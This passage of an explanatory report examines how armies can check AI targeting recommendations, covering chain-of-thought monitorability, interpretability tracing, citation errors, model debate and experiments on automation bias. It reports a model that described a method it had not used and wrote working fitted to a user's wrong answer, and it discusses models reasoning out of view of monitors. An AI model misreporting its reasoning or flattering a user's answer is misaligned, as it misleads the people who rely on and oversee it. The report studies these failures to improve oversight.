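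Future models may also write out less of their reasoning. Some researchers are developing models that do part of their reasoning in internal numbers without turning it into words. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites such work and a September report in Fortune that a new architecture in OpenAI's Astra model had alarmed safety experts, who worried that it would make models harder to control. An army that relies on chains of thought should check before switching models whether the new one still writes them in full.

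### Tracing the computation itself

A more direct approach is to ignore what the model writes about itself and examine its internal numbers. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in March 2025, is the best-known attempt. The researchers trained a more readable substitute for part of the network, made of "features" that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a place name or the last digit of a number. For a single prompt, they drew a graph of which features activated which others on the way to the answer. They then tested the graph by suppressing or boosting features in the original model and checking whether its output changed as expected from the graph.

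When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to add 36 and 59, it estimated the rough size of the sum along one path and computed the last digit along another, then combined the two to get 95. When asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, a correct method taught in school but not the method it had used.

In the second case, the researchers gave the model a hard calculation and told it that the user had got 4 by hand. The model wrote out what looked like working that led to 4. The graph showed that it had started from the user's answer and chosen an intermediate result to fit it. Someone who read only the working would have taken it as independent confirmation of the user's answer. An analyst who asks a model to check a suspected target could get the same false confirmation.

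The method is slow and often fails. Anthropic's researchers said their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that it took a person a few hours to understand one, even for prompts of a few dozen words. Intelligence prompts run to thousands of words. Even at three hours each, 1,000 recommendations would take 3,000 hours, and about 750 would remain unexplained at that success rate. The graphs also don't explain how the model chose which earlier words to draw on, which is a serious gap when someone needs to know why it relied on one report and ignored another.

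These figures are from early 2025. Two months later, Anthropic released software that draws such graphs automatically for some open-weight models, though people still have to interpret them. Tracing also requires access to the model's internals, so an army could trace an open-weight model such as Nvidia's Nemotron itself but would need the supplier's help with a closed one.

A probe, a small classifier that detects one property in the model's internal numbers, much as the concept-based methods for images do, takes less computation than tracing. Young mentions research that uses probes to find information about an answer's correctness that is missing from the chain of thought. A probe can run on every output, whereas tracing is better suited to examining a sample of cases before an army adopts a model, or to investigating a single mistake, such as the one involving the Chinese ship, if someone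 kept the exact prompt and the model.

### When checking each step is enough

An operator could reasonably object that none of this matters if every step in the text links to a record and someone checks every link, because the argument can then be judged by the records, whatever happened inside the model.

The objection is right about fabricated evidence. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The opposing lawyers looked for the cases and couldn't find them, which exposed the problem without any study of ChatGPT. If a chatbot invented an entry in a ship's manifest, someone could likewise catch it by checking the manifest. If it misread a real entry, they would still check the manifest, but they would need more skill because they would have to know what the goods are.

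Evidence the text omits is harder to deal with. Suppose a manifest lists vacuum pumps and stainless-steel valves, and a model reports that a weapons programme could use both. The links work and the statements are true, but the model has left out another page of the same file, which shows that the buyer is a dairy. An operator could check every step in the text without seeing that page.

If the model read the missing page but left it out because the analyst had asked about weapons, a faithful account of its reasons would reveal this. If the software never retrieved the page, even a perfectly faithful account would not mention it. The Decoder counts the analyst's note about the school in Minab among the two central failures that investigators found. That note is an example of the second case, because it sat in an unconnected system. AI is supposed to close such gaps, but a summary could still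 omit the note once the systems are connected.

Slanted selection is a subtler problem because each omitted item may be unimportant by itself. Suppose a ship has 40 items of cargo. Each item has a 10% chance of looking suspicious if the ship is ordinary, and a 30% chance if it is carrying weapons parts. A model reports three suspicious items, all genuine. How strong is this evidence that the ship is carrying weapons parts?

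If someone had picked three items at random and all three looked suspicious, the likelihood ratio would be 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. If 1% of such ships carry weapons parts, the probability would rise to 21%. But if the model searched all 40 items for the most suspicious ones, it would find at least three on about 78% of ordinary ships and on practically every weapons ship. The likelihood ratio would then be only about 1.3, and the probability would rise only to 1.3%. The two reports could be identical, so a reader would need to know how the model chose the items to tell them apart.

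An operator could find out which sources the model consulted without trusting the model's own description. The software around the model can log every search it ran and every document it opened. The log might show, for example, that the model opened 40 documents and cited three. This record is accurate regardless of what the model writes, but it can't show how much weight the model gave each document.

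The hint test also works on a single case. An analyst who suspects that a request's wording influenced the answer can ask again in a fresh session without mentioning weapons, or ask for the best evidence that the cargo is civilian. If the identification changes, the first answer depended at least partly on the question. If it stays the same, the analyst has learned less, because both runs used the same model and records.

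### How often citations are wrong

Checking each step requires accurate citations, and models often get these wrong. A cited source may not exist, or it may not support the sentence it accompanies. The second error is worse for a hurried reader, because the link opens and the document looks relevant.

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) examined how well citations supported the answers of four AI search engines. Only 51.5% of the sentences were fully supported by their citations, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The first figure is lower partly because some sentences had no citation.

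Restricting a model to a trusted collection of documents reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford tested commercial legal research tools that search databases of real cases and statutes. Vendors had advertised some of these tools as free of hallucinations. *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) reports that the tools gave false information, or cited a source that didn't support the claim, in 17% to 33% of responses. Most documents in an intelligence database are genuine, as in a legal one, so an army should expect a model to misread documents more often than it invents them.

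In a larger test by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, published in October 2025, journalists in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers that four popular assistants gave to questions about the news, and found serious sourcing problems in 31%. Developers have since replaced all of these products or the models behind them, so the rates don't describe the tools of late 2026. None of the studies used intercepts, satellite images or machine-translated calls. An army would have to measure the error rate of its own tools by having analysts open a random sample of citations and judge whether each supports its claim.

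Even a low error rate adds up over a whole report. If each citation has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a report with ten citations has a 40% chance of containing at least one bad one. Software can easily confirm that a document exists and that a quotation appears in it word for word, which would catch most outright fabrications. It can't reliably establish that the quotation means what the report claims, so a person still has to read the source, as someone had to read the Chinese ship's manifest.

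A citation can also be unfaithful even when the cited document supports the claim. A model may write a claim because it was common in its training data and then attach a document that happens to agree, which Wallat and colleagues (2024) call post-rationalisation. As with the false reason displayed for Christo's rating, the risk is in later cases, where a claim familiar from the training data may be out of date.

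### Training models to write checkable arguments

Developers can also train a model to write so that its mistakes are easier to find. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They first trained a strong model only to get the right answers. It got more answers right, but its solutions became harder to follow, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors in judging them.

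The researchers then trained the strong model against a much smaller model, the verifier, which had to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The strong model was rewarded in some rounds for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in others for incorrect solutions that it accepted. These incorrect solutions exposed the verifier to new kinds of mistake, which it learned to spot. Over the rounds, the correct solutions also became easier for people to check, although no people took part in the training. However, the strong model's accuracy improved only about half as much as when it was trained for right answers alone.

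The method needs problems with known answers, which are rare in intelligence work. A mathematics problem also contains everything needed to solve it, so a verifier can find any flaw by reading the problem and the solution. With a targeting file, the evidence of a flaw may be in a document the verifier has never seen. Training a model to satisfy a verifier that reads only the text would not reward it for mentioning the dairy.

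Having two models debate each other deals with this better. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested it in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two copies of a model read a long story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judges couldn't read the story, but software marked which of the debaters' quotations appeared in it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had only the question. Weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%.

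In the ship example, the model arguing for ordinary cargo would have had good reason to quote the page about the dairy. The arrangement resembles the way intelligence agencies assign someone to argue the other side. It depends on both debaters seeing the same complete file, and two copies of one model may misread an entry in the same way. The experiment also offered two answers, one of them correct, but a building's true use may be something neither debater proposes.

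For narrow parts of a report, developers can make the reasoning faithful by design. Young describes a method called Faithful CoT, in which a model translates a question into computer code and a separate program runs the code to get the answer. Because the code produced the answer, anyone who can read the code can check the reasoning. The method would suit a question such as whether a ship could have reached a port by a certain date. It doesn't work for questions that can't be translated into code, and someone must still verify the inputs, including the ship's position and speed.

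## How people decide when given scores, explanations or both

Checkable reasons prevent mistakes only if the operator uses them. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) relays Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's account of an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first. He changed his mind, and then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little idea of why the software had flagged them.

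One man's habit can't show how common this is, or whether a score or an explanation would have changed it. Researchers have tested the effects of scores and explanations on doctors, pilots, military cadets and paid volunteers.

### Trust, accuracy and appropriate reliance

These experiments measure different outcomes, which are easy to confuse. Trust is how much people say they believe a system, or how often they take its advice. Accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct. Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

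Suppose two operators review the same 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right:

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 90 of 90 | 83 of 90 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Correct decisions | 90 | 91 |

A and B are almost equally accurate, but A approves ten mistaken targets and B approves two. A would probably also report more trust in the system, so an experiment that measured only trust could rank the worse safeguard higher.

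Automation bias can lead an operator to act on a wrong output, or to do nothing because the software raised no alarm. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, give the example of the US Patriot air-defence system, which was involved in two accidents that killed three people in 2003. An automated aid had made an error, and the established practice was to default to the automatic settings.

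People also reject good advice from algorithms, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress. A remedy that only made operators more suspicious would prevent some accidents and cause others.

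### What confidence scores change

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested confidence scores that they had found to be well calibrated. They recruited 72 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant judged whether each of 40 people from a 1994 US census file earned more than $50,000, based on eight facts such as age and occupation. Participants answered first and could then switch to the AI's answer. Half of them saw a confidence score, worded as how many times out of ten the model was right on similar people.

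Participants who saw scores switched to the AI's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those without scores switched about equally often at every confidence level. The scores helped people decide when to trust the AI but did not make their final answers more accurate. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI. They did worse than the AI at every confidence level, so even when a low score made them doubt the AI's answer, their own was less likely to be right.

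Some participants also knew the person's marital status, which the model did not have. This made little difference, probably because including it raised a model's accuracy only from 83% to 84%. A target analyst might have much more to add, such as a new image or knowledge of the town. But if low-scoring cases are passed to an analyst who sees only what the program saw, the analyst will find most of them hard too.

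The most favorable result for confidence scores comes from aviation. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration*, studied a neural-network aid that helps pilots detect and respond to ice on an aircraft. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots flew approaches in a simulator. One group knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other had a display of the aid's current confidence and how it had changed. Pilots with the display had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working.

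Those pilots had skills the aid lacked and could see within seconds how the aircraft responded. A target analyst rarely learns whether a recommendation was right, so analysts may not get the same benefit.

Scores helped less in a medical experiment. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The AI was right 81% of the time. The clinicians worked through ten images alone, ten with the AI's label, ten with probability scores added, and two further sets with the suspected tumour also marked. Compared with the label alone, scores below 90% reduced the clinicians' trust and slowed them down. When scores were 90% or more, accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower than with the label alone, which the researchers attribute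 to overreliance.

That drop is weak evidence because everyone saw the conditions in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have caused it. The paper also reports a much larger fall of 8.7 points for low scores as not significant, which is odd and may be a misprint. According to the abstract, high scores substantially increased trust, but the paper's table shows no significant increase. The finding that a low score slows people down is more believable.

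Le and colleagues used the counterfactuals described earlier to test whether explaining the confidence score helps. They showed 180 people examples of the AI's predictions about incomes or about employees leaving a company. One group saw only the predictions, and the others also saw a table or graph of how changing a fact about a person would change the AI's confidence. Participants then had to predict which of three people the AI would be most confident about.

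Both kinds of explanation improved people's choices and increased their reported trust. But predicting a program's confidence is different from judging whether its answer is true, and Le and colleagues did not test whether anyone made better decisions. If explaining a score raises trust in both right and wrong answers, it could make an operator more like A.

### What explanations add

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the score with a chart of how much each fact contributed to the prediction, measured in Shapley values. Participants who saw the chart switched to the model's prediction about as often as those given no extra information, whatever the model's confidence, and were no more accurate. The researchers had hoped that people would be wary of uncertain predictions when the chart showed no strong reasons on either side. The comparison used only nine people per group,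 so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

A larger experiment had a similar result. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, a team that included US Army researchers, tested 300 people in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020). Half predicted incomes, and the other half predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Within each task, 50 people had no AI, 50 saw an AI's prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with an explanation, which was a short rule sufficient to determine the prediction.

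When predicting incomes, where the AI was right about 84% of the time, people who saw its predictions did better than people who didn't. Adding the rule as an explanation did not significantly improve their results. When predicting reoffending, where the AI was right 69% of the time, the predictions didn't help, with or without the rule. Only 14 of the 200 people with AI assistance were more accurate than the AI, and ten of those had seen no explanation.

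The AI-only group matters because without it, the researchers could have compared people who had explanations with people who had no AI at all, and wrongly credited the explanations with the improvement. They planned the experiment to detect medium-sized effects, so a small benefit from explanations remains possible.

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Neither explanations nor confidence scores from the AI made a significant difference. Most of these experiments predate the wide use of language models.

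The two 2020 experiments tested model explanations, which were charts or rules showing how the model weighed the facts about each person. Participants already had those facts, so the explanations gave them no new evidence. An operator checking a target needs to know that a photograph is ten years old or that two reports share a source, and participants in these experiments received nothing comparable. The results are evidence against showing operators charts of feature weights, but they leave open whether a full reasoning chain would help.

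### Why explanations can make wrong answers more convincing

Zhang and colleagues point to an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting deceptive texts, in which the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%. Explanations made people accept more of the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Accuracy still rose because the AI was so much better than they were. If people accepted half its answers at random and used their own judgment on the rest, they would be right about 69% of the time. Accepting 80% of its answers at random would raise their accuracy to about 80%, even though they would be no better at noticing its errors.

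Readers may also fail to recognise a bad explanation. In *Painting the black box white*, Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues (2022) gave 44 cardiology residents and specialists 20 electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with diagnoses from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Each diagnosis came with a written explanation that the doctors believed the AI had produced. A cardiologist had actually written the explanations, and had made eight of the 20 wrong or not fully relevant.

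The doctors did not rate the faulty explanations significantly lower than the sound ones. Doctors who rated the explanations higher also tended to change their diagnoses more often after seeing the AI's output. This correlation can't show that the explanations caused the changes, but it is worrying that specialists had trouble telling good reasons from bad ones in their own field.

Explanations can lead people to over-rely on AI for several likely reasons. A specific, fluent explanation suggests that the system knows the subject. It can also make the reader fixate on one answer, as Miller warns. And people avoid the effort of checking an answer when the explanation already looks satisfactory. In maze experiments by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), explanations did reduce overreliance when the task was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easier to check. An explanation that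 gives an operator a quick way to test a claim may therefore work better than one that only supports it.

Studies of language models fit this pattern. In a 2023 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, 80 people checked factual claims using a search engine or explanations written by a language model. People using the explanations were faster than those using the search engine and about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. A 2025 study of 308 people by Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the answers came with sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

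This supports showing provenance on the screen, although analysts face a much harder task than ordinary users answering factual questions. Those users may settle a question by opening a source, while an analyst may need a linguist to understand an intercepted call.

### Experiments on military decisions

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simplified military task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described each adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested. They called this "confidence", but it described the adviser's preparation, not the adviser's certainty about a particular aircraft.

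The chance of switching after AI advice was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI. It rose to 25% for those with a moderate amount and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little familiarity can produce overconfidence in AI. Armies that rely on a short training course could therefore make their soldiers overconfident.

Switching isn't always a mistake, however. In practice rounds, participants identified only 2.65 of five aircraft correctly on average, little better than guessing, so they had little to lose by taking advice.

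In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 West Point cadets and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. Cadets changed their answers roughly 40% less often. The figures are 6.5% against 11.6% in the paper's text, but 14% against 23% in its tables. On the easier aircraft, members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets were less prone to automation bias.

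They suggest that military education may be part of the reason, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. A simpler explanation for at least some of the difference is that the cadets had better reason to keep their own answers, because they got 77% of the practice aircraft right and the public got 52%. The public survey also dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

Cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the description made little difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Paying attention to testing is sensible in general, but in this experiment the advice was right or wrong at random, so the description gave cadets no information about the aircraft in front of them. An officer who hears that a targeting system is well tested could make the same mistake about a particular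 building.

### What reduces automation bias

One remedy for overreliance is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in 2021 with 199 people, who chose which ingredients to replace to make meals healthier. Some had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. Together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations. But participants disliked the most effective designs most, and people who enjoy thinking hard benefited more.

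An analyst who decides before seeing the AI's output has an independent judgment to compare with it, and a disagreement shows where to look. This doesn't guarantee scepticism, since doctors in Cabitza and colleagues' experiment who made their own diagnosis first still trusted AI more at the end than at the start. For targeting, someone would also have to hide the label when the building appears, and an analyst who knows that the screen shows only suspicious buildings could still make a good guess at the label.

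The software can also require a specific check before the analyst accepts a recommendation. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs prompt people to think critically about an output and verify it independently. For a walled compound with one old record, the software could require the analyst to open a recent image and mark the entrance. Ticking a box labelled "I have verified this target" would be much quicker, but it would be little evidence that the analyst had checked anything. Commanders can also bypass a check, as they reportedly did with the warnings before the strike on the school in Minab.

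Constant prompts lose their effect. A presentation in the archive of NDIA, a US defence-industry association, recommends prompting people only when their trust is clearly higher or lower than the system's performance justifies, drawing on a 2020 study by Okamura and Yamada. Software could, for example, prompt an analyst who has accepted 50 recommendations in a row without opening a source. It could detect this from the analyst's actions, even if nobody knew which recommendations were wrong.

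Miller's proposal to present evidence without a recommendation has less direct support. Si and colleagues tested a similar approach by having the language model argue both for and against a claim. This reduced overreliance, but people still did no better than with a search engine. For Building 27, arguments for both "drone workshop" and "joinery workshop" might help the analyst avoid fixing on one answer, but they couldn't supply the missing translation.

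All these remedies take time. In Alufaisan and colleagues' study, each extra second participants spent on an income prediction was associated with about one percentage point more accuracy, but extra time made no difference to predictions of reoffending. More time helps when closer study can reveal something useful. No experiment described here measured how long a forced check takes in targeting or how many wrong targets it stops.

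### From the laboratory to combat

Most participants in these experiments were amateurs paid small sums, and a wrong answer usually cost them a few cents. Professional analysts know more and have stronger reasons to be careful. They also work long shifts, under superiors who want targets, against an enemy who tries to deceive them.

Another difference is how often the AI is wrong. In laboratory studies, it is often wrong in 15% to 50% of cases, partly because researchers need enough errors to study. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. People also miss things more often when they are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained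 one, and 30% when only 1% did. An operator whose system is right 98% of the time may therefore miss a larger share of its errors than the laboratory studies of AI suggest, although there are fewer errors to miss.

A targeting system also usually shows its label before the operator has made a judgment, whereas Zhang's participants and the cadets all made their own judgment before seeing the advice. Judging first is one of the remedies for overreliance, so the researchers measured overreliance with that remedy already in place.

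None of these experiments tested serving target analysts on real targeting software, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to a war. The cadet experiment comes closest, but its participants were students judging drawings of aircraft. The qualitative lessons are safer to apply, especially that people can trust a system more without getting better at spotting its errors, and that a reviewer helps most when they know something the system doesn't.

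### The time needed to review 5,000 targets a day

According to Manson, as GZERO Media reports, Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models, and about 5,000 afterwards. These figures describe what the system can process, not how many targets commanders approve or strike. If people reviewed all 5,000, they would need this much time:

| Review per target | Person-hours a day | Reviewers on eight-hour shifts |
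|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 28 | 4 |
| 5 minutes | 417 | 52 |
| 30 minutes | 2,500 | 313 |

One Israeli officer said he spent twenty seconds on each Lavender target, though Kahn and colleagues think early reports of such short reviews were probably wrong. Five minutes is enough to read a short reasoning chain and open a source or two. In half an hour, a reviewer might be able to compare old and new images or call a linguist. The figures in the table exclude breaks and would double with a second independent reviewer.

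Fifty-two reviewers is a small number for a large command. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps once used Maven and 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. Adding 52 reviewers to those 20 people would still save over 95% of the staff. If an army says it has no time to read the reasons, that is partly because it has chosen to use the saved staff time on more targets.

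A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, a widely cited figure for the war with Iran, would leave about 86 seconds per decision. That is correct if one team handles every target in turn, but ten teams working in parallel would have more than 14 minutes for each.

Adding senior commanders is harder than adding analysts. A commander who spends five minutes on each target can consider 144 in a 12-hour day. Personally approving 1,000 in the same time would leave about 43 seconds for each. More analysts can't fix this, so either more officers need the authority to approve strikes, or the commander has to rely on other people's checks for most targets.

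### Slowing down or choosing cases

An army could limit nominations to the number its reviewers can handle. Twenty reviewers spending five minutes on each target can check 1,920 in an eight-hour shift, and the rest would wait. This works well for buildings, which don't move, and for target lists that planners prepare before a war, but badly for a missile launcher that may fire within minutes. Someone would also have to decide which targets to review first, though low-priority targets would then be reviewed later rather than poorly.

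The War on the Rocks commentary argues that armed forces should redesign their review process because its present form can't work at machine speed. It proposes using AI as a permanent opponent that tests each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. It also concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. An AI critic that read the same outdated database as the system it was checking could approve that system's mistake.

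A military can reserve full reasoning chains and longer reviews for some targets instead of slowing down every decision. Suppose 100 of 5,000 recommendations are wrong, and a five-minute review catches 60% of the errors it covers. Reviewing all 5,000 catches 60 errors and takes 52 people. If a filter selects 1,000 recommendations that include 80 of the errors, about ten people can review them and catch 48. If the filter is no better than chance, the same ten people catch 12.

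Almost everything therefore depends on how the filter chooses. The confidence score can contribute, but a filter that used nothing else could miss errors with high scores, like the controller that Lowrance and colleagues designed. Better criteria would draw on facts the model's confidence may not reflect:

- the age of the newest evidence about the target's present use;
- whether the conclusion rests on a single source, or on several that might share an origin;
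- any conflict with a no-strike list, a public map or another database;
- conditions unlike those in which the developers tested the system;
- the number of civilians likely to be nearby, and whether the target is a person;
- any warning that somebody has dismissed.

The school in Minab would have met the first criterion, and a comparison with public maps might also have caught it. Each criterion works only if the software records the relevant information, so a target whose image has no recorded date should get full review. The remaining targets would still need enough evidence for an analyst to verify them, because the legal duties apply to every attack.

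Reviewers should also spot-check the targets the filter did not select. In the example, 20 errors remain among these 4,000 targets. A random sample of 200 would contain one error on average, but more than a third of such samples would contain none. Finding no errors on one day is therefore weak evidence, so the sampling has to continue throughout the campaign. Supervisors could also insert recommendations they know to be wrong, much as airports insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans. This would measure how many errors reviewers catch and give them practice at finding rare ones. The software would have to make it impossible for a test case to reach a weapon.

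Somebody will be tempted to loosen the criteria when reviewers fall behind, much as officers reportedly lowered Lavender's threshold. For example, a commander could raise the maximum age of an image from one year to ten. The command should set the criteria before an operation and record who changes them, when and why.
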